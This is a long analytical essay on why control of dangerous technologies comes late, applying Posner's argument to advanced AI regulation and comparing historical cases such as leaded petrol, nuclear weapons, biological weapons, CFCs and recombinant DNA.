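Posner's complaint about lawyers is part of a wider complaint about scientific ignorance. He cites surveys in which only a third of American adults knew what a molecule was and 39 percent thought astrology was scientific. *How to reduce the catastrophic risks* also suggests that the legal profession may be making catastrophe more likely by exaggerating how much strong measures against terrorism would reduce civil liberties. Parson replied that Posner ignored a matching fault among champions of security, who had not shown that they could be trusted with those liberties.

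Antitrust lawyers, whom Posner cites as an example to follow, could master enough economics because it is public knowledge, available from textbooks and from economists whom each side in a case can hire. But a court can't learn from public sources whether an unreleased AI model could help somebody make a pathogen. It needs access to the model and people able to test it. The company that built the model controls that access and employs many of those people, which would be an obstacle even for a judge with a doctorate in computer science.

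Governments have to compete for engineers with the companies they want to oversee, whose staff also work with the newest models every day. An agency without enough engineers must rely on what the companies choose to tell it. According to digi.no, lobbyists and policy experts see the rise in lobbying spending partly as an effort to build a more permanent presence in Washington. Officials who cannot test a model themselves will probably learn a good deal about it from the companies' lobbyists.

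Control is still possible when companies know more about their products than regulators do. Drug regulators, for example, make companies run trials and hand over the results. This method depends on knowing what to test for, which is much harder when one AI system can write software, give medical advice and operate a computer without supervision.

The public seems to trust neither the government nor AI companies. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67 percent of adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. About six in ten lacked confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly. Public confidence is a poor measure of an agency's technical skill, since few people know who works there. But low confidence may help explain why 86 percent of those in the Quinnipiac poll wanted independent safety standards for AI companies.

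### Free riding and rivalry

When a danger crosses borders, each country would like other countries to pay for protection. Posner expects smaller and poorer countries to wait for richer ones to act, and the richer ones may hold back because they don't want to reward the others for waiting. He adds that poor countries often have weak or corrupt governments and spend less per person on safety. These two reasons matter little for advanced AI, because the countries building it are neither poor nor weakly governed.

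Posner does not think free riding always prevents effective control. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change exempted China, but he argued that a heavy tax on car emissions in North America, Europe and Japan would push manufacturers everywhere to develop cleaner cars. The rich countries would get most of the benefit of their policy even if China did nothing. Something similar could happen with AI products, since a Chinese company that wanted to sell in Europe would have to meet European rules.

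In a race for power, however, the obstacle to control is fear of the other country, and an offer to share the costs would do little to remove it. If the United States alone paid to track every dangerous asteroid, it would lose some money but be just as safe as if everyone had contributed. If it alone held back its most advanced AI, a Chinese system could still cause a disaster, and the United States would also have given up its lead. A country that is three months ahead may therefore reject any safety rule that takes four months to satisfy, even if the rule costs little otherwise.

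American policy uses this argument. Ortutay and Sanders report that Trump opposes slowing AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage. Ordinary Americans care less about the race than he does. In the same poll, about half thought it highly important for the government to promote innovation, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

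Voters put human control first even though few of them think the United States leads China in AI. In a Pew Research Center survey, 36 percent said that China was more advanced, 12 percent said the United States was, and 33 percent were unsure. The strongest public models in late 2026 are American, so many voters underestimate their country's position. The government cites the danger of falling behind even though the United States is ahead.

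The appeal to rivalry with China may be partly an excuse. A company that opposes a rule because of its cost has reason to talk about China instead, and outsiders will find it hard to tell the two motives apart. But rivalry also explains why people who say they fear a technology go on building it, which Posner's account leaves puzzling. A developer may believe that if it stops, a less careful competitor will get there first. A binding rule can solve that problem within one country by restraining every company equally, but no government can impose such a rule on both the United States and China.

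### Constant or growing delay

Posner does not ask which of the causes he identifies get worse over time. Some depend on things that hardly change, such as the length of a politician's term, while others depend on things that grow with the technology or the industry behind it.

| Cause | What the delay depends on | Likely trend |
|---|---|---|
| Short terms | Length of time in office | Constant |
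| Limited attention | Number of new dangers competing for officials' time | Growing, until a danger becomes a public issue |
| False alarms | Failed warnings since the last real disaster | Growing, then falling sharply after a disaster |
| Political spending | Size and profits of the industry | Growing while the industry grows |
| Lawyers' unease with science | Legal training | Roughly constant |
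| Private expertise | Gap in knowledge between companies and government | Growing if companies learn faster |
| Free riding | Number of countries that must contribute | Constant |
| International rivalry | Size of the lead and the value of keeping it | Growing as AI becomes more useful to states |

The causes that stay constant can still leave people more exposed if capability grows faster, but they do not show that control is slowing down. Posner's best general argument that it is slowing would combine his figures on the scientific workforce with his point about attention. If more scientists produce more new dangers while officials have the same number of hours in the day, each danger should wait longer for officials' attention. AI seems to have received that attention ahead of other dangers, so the argument may hold for other technologies but not for AI.

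Rivalry, private expertise and political money fit AI better, and all three could plausibly lengthen the delay, but there is still little evidence that they are doing so. The lobbying figures show fast growth over only one year, and a fall in public confidence between surveys is weak evidence of what regulators can do. Rivalry could also ease if both governments came to fear losing control of AI more than they feared each other.

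A frightening accident would affect some of these causes more than others. Officials would soon make time for the subject, and money might follow as quickly as it did for defence against bioterrorism in 2003. But most of the engineers who understood the failed system would still work for the company that built it, and each government would still be unsure whether the other would stop.

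## Technologies that were controlled late

Some frightening accidents have led to a law within months, while others, just as widely reported, changed very little for half a century. The histories of medicines, leaded petrol, nuclear weapons and biological weapons include examples of both. Each history has the four dates described earlier (first capability, first public warning, first binding rule and first evidence that the rule worked), although several of the dates are debatable.

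### Medicines in the United States

A 1906 American law allowed companies to sell poisonous medicine as long as they didn't misbrand it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforced the law, wanted Congress to replace it, and its staff collected harmful products that were legal to show why. FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's own history, describes an eyelash dye that blinded at least one woman and a radium tonic that killed its users slowly. A reporter called the collection "The American Chamber of Horrors". A new bill reached Congress in 1933 and stayed there for five years, partly because of a dispute over which agency should police drug advertising.

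In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug that patients had taken safely as tablets and powder. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then sent out 633 shipments (Ballentine, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, 1981). Nobody tested whether it was toxic, and the law did not require anyone to. The mixture killed 105 patients (*Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug*, 1995), many of them children with sore throats.

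Before these deaths, medical journals had reported that diethylene glycol damages the kidneys, and a few animal tests would have confirmed it. But no one was required to check the journals or run the tests.

The FDA could seize the medicine only because of its name. An "elixir" is supposed to contain alcohol, and this one had none, so Massengill had misbranded it. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no power to recover it. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists searched for the bottles and recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. Those six gallons caused all the deaths. At the same rate, the whole batch would have killed more than 4,000 people.

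Doctors in Oklahoma reported the first deaths on 11 October 1937, and President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act eight and a half months later, on 25 June 1938. The act required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. Congress could act this quickly because a bill was already waiting and, as Ballentine notes, members had settled most of their disagreements. Without the earlier years of drafting and argument, outrage over the deaths might have produced a worse law or none.

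The best early evidence that the law worked came from thalidomide, a German sedative that went on sale in 1956, spread to more than 40 countries, and was also given to pregnant women for morning sickness. According to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, refused to approve it because there was too little clinical evidence, especially about long-term use, and she held out while the company pressed her and her superiors. By the autumn of 1961, foreign health officials had connected the drug to severe limb defects in newborns. Thousands of children worldwide had these defects, while the FDA found 17 cases in the United States.

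Kelsey's success also showed how weak the law was. An application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA intervened, so the public's safety depended on an official willing to keep objecting. Merrell had meanwhile distributed the drug to nearly 20,000 Americans, some of them pregnant, without the agency's knowledge.

Congress passed amendments on 10 October 1962 that ended automatic approval of drugs, gave the FDA closer oversight of trials, and required companies to prove that a drug worked. The last requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. It came out of hearings that Senator Estes Kefauver had begun in 1959, mainly about drug prices. The thalidomide scandal led Congress to pass the requirement, but Kefauver's price controls failed.

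Ineffective drugs were nevertheless a large problem. The FDA concluded that about a third of the new drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962 did not work, but it did not finish 98 percent of that review until 1984. During much of the review, critics argued that the new rules kept useful medicines from American patients longer than from patients elsewhere. People can also die because a drug arrives late, and those deaths are much harder to count than the 105 from the elixir.

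### Leaded petrol

Massengill's customers fell ill within days or weeks, so doctors could connect the illness to the drug, whereas lead from car exhausts harmed almost everyone over a period of years.

Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors discovered in 1922 that tetraethyl lead stops an engine from "knocking", which made more powerful cars possible. Leaded petrol went on sale on 1 February 1923. The previous October, chemistry professor William Mansfield Clark had written to the US Public Health Service to warn of "a serious menace to the public health". Rosner and Markowitz describe the response to his letter in *A 'Gift of God'?*. One official wanted experiments, but the director whose division would have run them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. When the Surgeon General asked the manufacturers for evidence, Midgley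 replied that they had no experimental data but expected the average street to be almost free of lead.

General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to study the question. The contract forbade the usual progress reports to the press, and by 1924 the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, had won the right to approve the bureau's papers before publication. Officials avoided the word "lead" in their internal letters in case a newspaper got hold of one.

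In October 1924, five workers died and 35 fell seriously ill at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that employed 49 people to process the lead additive for petrol. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded petrol. Measured to the first binding rule, the governance lag was less than two years, but New York's ban lasted only a little over three years, and other bans ended sooner.

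The accident may have drawn attention away from the larger danger. By blaming careless workers, manufacturers could present the deaths as a matter of factory discipline. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, was more worried about exposure in the streets. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes an April 1925 speech in which he came very close to predicting what happened. He said that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed.

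The Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925, where an Ethyl representative described the additive as an "apparent gift of God". Critics wanted the company to prove that the additive was safe, while most public health experts wanted proof of harm before supporting a ban. Ethyl suspended sales, and a committee of leading scientists spent seven months studying 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers in Ohio. The committee found "no good grounds" for prohibition, but warned that longer use might cause chronic disease that its study could not detect, and urged Congress to fund further research. As Rosner and Markowitz report, Congress never did, and the later studies came from Ethyl and scientists it employed.

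Scientific uncertainty therefore lasted for decades partly because of who funded the research. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a similar pattern in fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how many fish people can safely catch, and political pressure leads officials to settle the doubt in favour of catching more. The 1925 committee was careful about what it did not know, but policymakers then treated its temporary finding as permanent.

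Before 1970 no federal agency had clear authority to protect Americans from environmental hazards. Congress then passed the Clean Air Act, and the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assigned two young employees to write a rule on lead in petrol. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, recall that colleagues left them alone because almost nobody expected them to succeed. A lobbyist for a manufacturer offered Hanson a better-paid job. The federal health department also opposed the rule, partly because some of its experts thought lead paint was the real danger to children and feared that attention to petrol would distract from it.

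An environmental group went to court, and in October 1973 the judges gave the EPA 30 days to decide whether to limit lead in gasoline. EPA (1973) announced limits that would fall from 1.7 grams of lead per gallon in 1975 to 0.6 grams in 1978, at an estimated cost of less than a tenth of a cent per gallon. The industry sued and won in January 1975, then lost before the full appeals court in March 1976. The industry had warned that the rule might close as many as 50 refineries, but Bridbord and Hanson report that only one small, old refinery closed, supposedly because of the lead rules.

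Changes in car technology also helped the regulators. Manufacturers were about to fit new cars with catalytic converters to meet other pollution limits, and lead ruins the converters, so the EPA had a second reason to require unleaded fuel. The EPA later cut the limit to 0.1 grams (EPA, 1985), and sales of leaded fuel eventually ended for road vehicles, though not for aircraft (EPA, 1996).

Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead in Americans' blood fell almost in parallel with the amount in their petrol. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022) reports that nearly 80 percent of young American children had at least 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in the late 1970s, and fewer than 5 percent did in the early 1990s. It also found declines in every country with suitable data. Other causes contributed too. In Christchurch, New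 Zealand, blood lead fell between 1978 and 1984 while the lead in petrol stayed the same. The University of Utah's *Banning lead in gas worked. The proof is in our hair* reports that old hair from family scrapbooks in Utah contained about a hundred times as much lead as hair does now, but most of the state's smelters closed at about the time the EPA acted against lead.

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimate that more than 170 million living Americans had high exposure to lead as young children. They put the total loss at 824 million IQ points as of 2015, or roughly 2.6 points per person in the country. No parent or doctor could notice a loss that small in one child. Researchers had trouble too while nearly every child had a lot of lead in the blood, because they had hardly any children with low levels for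 comparison. Bridbord and Hanson explain that scientists could identify the effects of low doses only after the phase-out had begun.

Most rich countries had banned leaded petrol by the 1980s, but 117 countries still used it in 2002, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). The programme led a campaign that paid for refinery upgrades and dealt with resistance from local oil dealers and lead producers. Algeria was the last country to stop using leaded petrol, in July 2021, about 98 years after it was first sold. The science was clear and unleaded petrol was available for at least the last third of that time.

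### Nuclear weapons

The atomic bomb's destructive effects were obvious immediately. Governments had the knowledge and power to restrain it, but rivalry between them was the main reason control came late.

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in Berlin in December 1938, and within weeks physicists in several countries saw that a bomb might be possible. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a private letter, drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, that told President Roosevelt about such bombs and hinted that Germany might be pursuing them. It was the physicists' first important warning to the American government, and it helped start an American bomb programme. In June 1945 James Franck and other scientists in that programme warned that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race, but their report was secret, so the public could not act on it.

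The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped two on Japan the following month. Estimates of deaths from the bombings by the end of that year range from about 110,000 to 210,000. These deaths may not belong in a history of late control, because the government that controlled the weapon used it deliberately. An inspection system would not have stopped a president who had decided to attack. The later risks of fallout, accident and mutual destruction fit Posner's claim better.

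In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate defence against atomic weapons and that no country could keep a monopoly on them. Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted governments to ban and destroy the weapons first and discuss inspection afterwards.

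Each side had asked the other to take the first risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own research while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed with no way to check whether the Soviet Union was secretly arming. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never put into effect. Historians disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any plan, since his own bomb programme was well under way.

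The United States had about nine bombs when Baruch spoke. By 1963 it had around 28,000, and the Soviet Union, which first tested a bomb in August 1949, had several thousand. Those two countries and Britain had set off more than 400 nuclear explosions above ground. The American test on Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954 was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died that September. The accident made fallout a public issue around the world.

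A treaty took another nine years. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened the American and Soviet governments, and on 5 August 1963 they and Britain signed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The Soviet Union had offered two or three a year, and the United States wanted at least seven. Tests in the open air did not require inspections because other countries could detect them from a distance. The three countries therefore banned the tests they could already monitor, and later carried out more tests underground than anyone had ever conducted above ground.

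This limited treaty quickly reduced fallout. Radioactive carbon in the Northern Hemisphere's atmosphere had roughly doubled before it began to fall in the mid-1960s. But France and China did not sign, and they continued testing in the open air, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which dealt with the spread of nuclear weapons, opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect on 5 March 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which tracks uranium and plutonium. The five countries that already had the weapons promised only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Their arsenals kept growing, and the world total peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986.

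President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. By the end of 1975 six had tested one, and today nine have them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped limit the spread, but so did American alliances, which gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build their own weapons. Inspection failed in at least one important case. Iraq was a member of the treaty but ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors did not uncover until after the Gulf War of 1991.

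### Biological weapons

The Geneva Protocol, signed in 1925 and in force from 1928, prohibited the use of biological weapons in war before any country is known to have used them on a large scale. Governments could still make and store them. Japan signed the protocol but did not ratify it until 1970. Its army experimented on prisoners in the 1930s and, from 1940, spread plague in Chinese cities by releasing infected fleas.

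President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972. Members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. The convention took effect on 26 March 1975 with no inspectors or other system for verifying compliance. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

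This happened partly because the American and British governments thought germs had little military value to countries with nuclear weapons and doubted that inspection could work. A factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can look much like one that grows them for weapons. A government can also destroy its stockpile before inspectors visit and grow another from a small sample. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whom Clancy cites, found that the main barrier to biological weapons was laboratory skill, whereas the main barrier to nuclear terrorism was access to materials. Inspectors cannot measure laboratory skill the way they can weigh plutonium.

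The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the official documents of the Biological Weapons Convention. While ratification was still under way, its leaders were expanding their weapons programme behind a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Some of its scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, the United States had no convincing way to show them that it was complying.

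In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax into the air, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected the truth within a year but could not prove it. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson was not able to visit the city until 1992. The team plotted where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

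Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, which the convention had not uncovered. The Soviet Union collapsed two years later, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the work had continued in violation of the convention and ordered it to stop. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites, but the arrangement broke down in the mid-1990s, before outsiders had seen Russia's main military laboratories. Outsiders still cannot confirm that all the work ended.

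Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent more than six years negotiating a system of declarations and visits, and the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching a determined cheat. The second objection was reasonable, because an inspection that wrongly clears a country can be worse than none. But without any system, honest members have no good way to reassure the others.

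The convention has probably had some effect, because hardly any government now openly defends owning biological weapons, and a government that wants them has to develop them in secret. But a treaty that members can break for nearly twenty years without being exposed does not effectively control the weapons. Treating 1975 as the date when control began would mean counting the Soviet programme's most productive years as a period when biological weapons were under control.

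### Comparing the lags

Nuclear weapons have two rows in the table because their fallout and their spread came under control at different times. The last column shows the time from the capability to the first evidence that a rule worked.

| Case | Capability | Public warning | Binding rule | First evidence that it worked | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe medicines, US | 1933 at the latest | 1933 | 1938 | 1961 | At least 28 years |
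| Leaded petrol, US | 1923 | 1924 | 1973 (local bans from 1924) | By 1980 | About 57 years |
| Nuclear fallout | 1945 | 1954 | 1963 | Mid-1960s | About 20 years |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 1945 | 1945 | 1970 | By 1975, in part | About 30 years |
| Biological weapons | 1940 | 1925 | 1928 for use, 1975 for possession | None that settles it | 86 years so far |

Credible warnings usually came early, so ignorance of the danger was rarely the main obstacle. This counts somewhat against Collingridge's view that people could control a technology at first but do not yet know enough to do so. In 1925 Henderson knew enough about lead to judge the danger correctly, and leaded petrol was still easy to give up. But the decision depended on proof of harm, which he could not provide.

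The lags do not get longer as the technologies get newer, as they would if Posner's claim were right. The oldest technology in the table has the longest completed lag. However, five rows are too few to establish a trend in either direction, and the dates do not all mark the same kind of event. The lag for medicines, for example, would be only five years if it were measured to the 1938 law.

The causes of these delays apply to advanced AI more readily than their lengths do. Chesterman (2025) notes in *Silicon Sovereigns* that companies released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford University tracked in 2022. Governments therefore depend on companies for much of their evidence, as the Public Health Service depended on General Motors. They also see AI as a contest between states, as they did nuclear weapons. Neither leaded petrol nor nuclear weapons presented both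 obstacles to the degree that AI does.

### Choosing cases by their outcome

This section covers these four technologies because they were controlled late, so their histories cannot show how often that happens. The table would look the same whether four technologies in ten had escaped control for decades or four in a thousand. The histories also cannot show that industry resistance or rivalry delays control, because the same pressures may have been present where control arrived on time. Finding out would require comparing late cases with early ones.

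The books that Chesterman reviews all look to history for guidance on AI, but the choice of examples can easily determine the lesson. Verity Harding picks the space race, in vitro fertilization and the internet, and concludes that democratic societies can shape a new technology. Someone who picked leaded petrol and anthrax would draw a gloomier conclusion from equally accurate history.

Cases of late control are still good evidence on narrower points. One example is enough to show that a large violation can continue despite a treaty, or that a credible early warning can fail. The elixir case likewise disproves the idea that legislatures are always slow.

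The four cases are also a biased sample because people survived all of them. The deaths of 105 patients led to a better law because more than a hundred million other Americans were alive to demand one. The harm from lead was enormous, but it came in small enough doses that societies could measure it, argue about it for decades and then stop causing it. Societies could not correct their mistakes this way after Posner's worst cases.

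Nuclear weapons come closest to those cases, and the absence of nuclear war since 1945 may be partly luck. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he could not have been sure. The absence of nuclear war is still some evidence that deterrence and treaties worked, at least in preventing wars that would have left survivors.

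## Technologies that were controlled early or in time

Posner's claim would be hard to defend if societies regularly controlled dangerous technologies before they did much damage. They have done so with gene splicing, blinding lasers, ozone-destroying chemicals, and research on human embryos. But some of these successes took surprisingly long when measured by the four dates used for medicines and leaded petrol.

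### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, joined DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours to a piece of bacterial DNA. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that laboratories use constantly and that lives in the human gut. Berg put off further work because he could not be sure that his staff were safe. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* adds that many people entering the field were biochemists, who thought of viruses as chemical reagents and had not learned a microbiologist's safety habits.

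By the summer of 1973 other researchers had put a working gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. Scientists at a conference that summer warned of the dangers, and in July 1974 Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking everyone to stop certain experiments until an international meeting could assess them. Many scientists protested, but they all stopped. About 150 of them met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, with lawyers and 16 journalists present, and most agreed to resume the experiments under strict rules.

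The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued its rules for recombinant DNA research in July 1976. They assigned each kind of experiment a level of physical protection, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers, and a level of biological protection. At the middle biological level, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Congress considered several bills to regulate the research but passed none. The NIH could still enforce its rules because it paid for most of the research and could withdraw the money.

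Enforceable rules for recombinant DNA research arrived about four years after the first experiments, but there may have been little danger to control. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, reports no documented hazard to public health from hundreds of millions of experiments over thirty years. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson, who also reviewed Posner's book, allows that such assessments may be closer to ritual than to real knowledge, and that people may simply have been lucky. Asilomar is good evidence that a profession can quickly halt its own work, though it gives much weaker support to the claim that the halt prevented harm.

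The meeting also left out biological warfare. Berg defends the omission by saying that laboratory accidents were the urgent question and other misuses seemed far off. But the Soviet biological weapons programme was expanding at the time, and its scientists later used genetic engineering. Posner's fear about gene splicing was of deliberate attack, which the NIH rules did nothing to prevent.

### Blinding lasers

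A portable laser can permanently blind a soldier up to a kilometre away. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* dates Sweden's first proposal for a ban to 1973. Doswald-Beck's *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) starts its account in 1986, when Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject at a Red Cross conference and most governments regarded such weapons as science fiction. Doswald-Beck was a lawyer for the International Committee of the Red Cross, which held four expert meetings on the subject between 1989 and 1991. Governments that opposed a ban argued that being blinded was better than being killed.

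Two laser weapons ended the indifference in 1995. The Chinese company Norinco offered a portable laser at an arms fair, with a leaflet advertising its power to "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes, and the US Army was about to buy a laser that fitted on a rifle. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes in May, 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense in July, and the Pentagon dropped its opposition to a treaty on 1 September. The army cancelled its rifle laser on 5 October, and a conference in Vienna adopted the ban on 13 October. Norinco made only about 22 of its weapons before stopping.

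The Vienna conference was mainly about landmines, which most armies had in their stores, but the talks on them broke down. In the same three weeks, the same governments banned blinding laser weapons, which hardly any army owned. This unusually close comparison supports Collingridge's point that people find a technology easier to give up before they depend on it. The comparison isn't perfect, because landmines were also much more useful.

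The protocol prohibits using or transferring lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, but not making them, because several governments objected that a production ban would require inspections. It also permits lasers aimed at optical equipment, although, as Doswald-Beck points out, a laser aimed at binoculars blinds the person using them.

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, think the ban on blinding lasers has held partly because it is so narrow. Armies may still use "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily and have much the same effect on the battlefield. The ban also depends on a laser's purpose, not its technical details, so better lasers have not made it obsolete. By contrast, the Hague declaration of 1899 banned shells that spread poison gas, and Germany got around this in the First World War by releasing gas from canisters.

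According to Doswald-Beck, the laser ban was the first since 1868 to prohibit a weapon before anyone had used it on the battlefield. It is therefore a real but rare exception to Posner's claim.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

Thomas Midgley, who had put lead in petrol, also developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Around 1930 they began to replace refrigerants that could poison people or catch fire, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans and foam. They seemed safe for more than forty years. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland explained that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation, and each chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

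The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, when other propellants were already cheap. Little more happened internationally until May 1985, when British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had been falling steeply every spring. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, thirteen years after scientists warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. The protocol at first required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs, but later amendments ended production almost everywhere and set up a fund to help poorer countries. Du Pont, the largest producer, had opposed regulation for years. It began to support international limits in 1986, probably in part because it expected to sell the replacements.

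Ozone-destroying chemicals over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The size of the hole in a single year is a poor guide to this trend. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole among the weakest since the early 1990s, whereas the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, attributed the 2026 hole's size to unusual winds and reported that it could have been one to two million square miles larger if the chemicals had still been at their peak.

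The ozone layer over Antarctica is about forty years from full recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that CFC-like chemicals that factories use as raw materials, together with space debris, could delay recovery by up to a decade. Hydrofluorocarbons, introduced as substitutes, spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to cut them too.

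Chance also helped. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that industry could have built the same products around bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. In that case, a severe ozone hole might have covered the whole world in the 1970s, before anyone understood the chemistry.

### Embryo research in Britain

British scientists fertilized human eggs outside the body in 1969, and Louise Brown, the first baby conceived this way, was born in England in July 1978. Critics had objected to the research since the early 1970s, some because they feared the children would be born damaged and others because they thought it wrong to experiment on embryos at all. In 1982 the government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to propose rules.

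The Warnock committee's 1984 report recommended a licensing authority and a ban on keeping embryos for research beyond fourteen days. At about that age the first trace of a body axis appears, and after it an embryo can no longer split into twins. Three of the committee's sixteen members opposed all research on embryos, and many politicians agreed with them. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have stopped the research, and its opponents defeated it only by using up the time available for debate. Medical bodies set up a voluntary licensing scheme that year, scientists campaigned for the research to continue, and in 1990 Parliament passed an act close to what the committee had proposed.

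The former Google DeepMind policy chief Verity Harding sees this as the closest parallel to today's arguments about AI. Chesterman is more doubtful, because fertility treatment has an unusually clear purpose, which makes it easier to agree on what falls outside it. The fourteen-day limit was also easy to obey, because nobody could keep an embryo alive for close to that long until 2016, when two teams reached about thirteen days and stopped. Now that the limit has begun to restrict research, the British regulator has proposed extending it to 28 days.

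### Comparing the dates

| Case | Capability | Public warning | Binding rule | First evidence that it worked | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, US | 1972 | 1973 | 1976, through funding | None possible, as no harm appeared | About 4 years, to the rule |
| Blinding lasers | Early 1980s, on British ships | 1973 or 1986 | 1998 (adopted 1995) | 1995, when the US Army cancelled its laser | About 13 years |
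| CFCs | About 1930 | 1974 | 1978 for US spray cans, 1989 for the treaty | About 2000 | About 70 years |
| Embryo research, UK | 1969 | 1971 | 1990 | 1991, when licensing began | About 22 years |

The lag is longer for CFCs than for leaded petrol (57 years), and about the same for embryo research as for nuclear fallout. Measuring the lag from the first warning doesn't separate the early cases from the late ones either. Britain took nineteen years to answer the critics of embryo research, while the United States replaced its weak drug law only five years after the campaign against it reached Congress.

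The important difference between these cases is how much harm people suffered before control worked. Recombinant DNA did no known damage, lasers blinded very few people, and the worst of the ozone loss never happened, but lead had already harmed tens of millions of children. The amount of harm done before control is therefore a better test of Posner's claim than the number of years control took.

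### What the early cases had in common

Five conditions seem to have helped, though not all of them were present every time.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA | Blinding lasers | CFCs | Embryo research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Visible activity | Mostly, through grants | Partly | Yes, in the air itself | Yes, through licences |
| Cheap substitute | Weakened bacteria | Dazzlers | Other propellants, later other coolants | Embryos under 14 days |
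| Shared professional body | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Small military value | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

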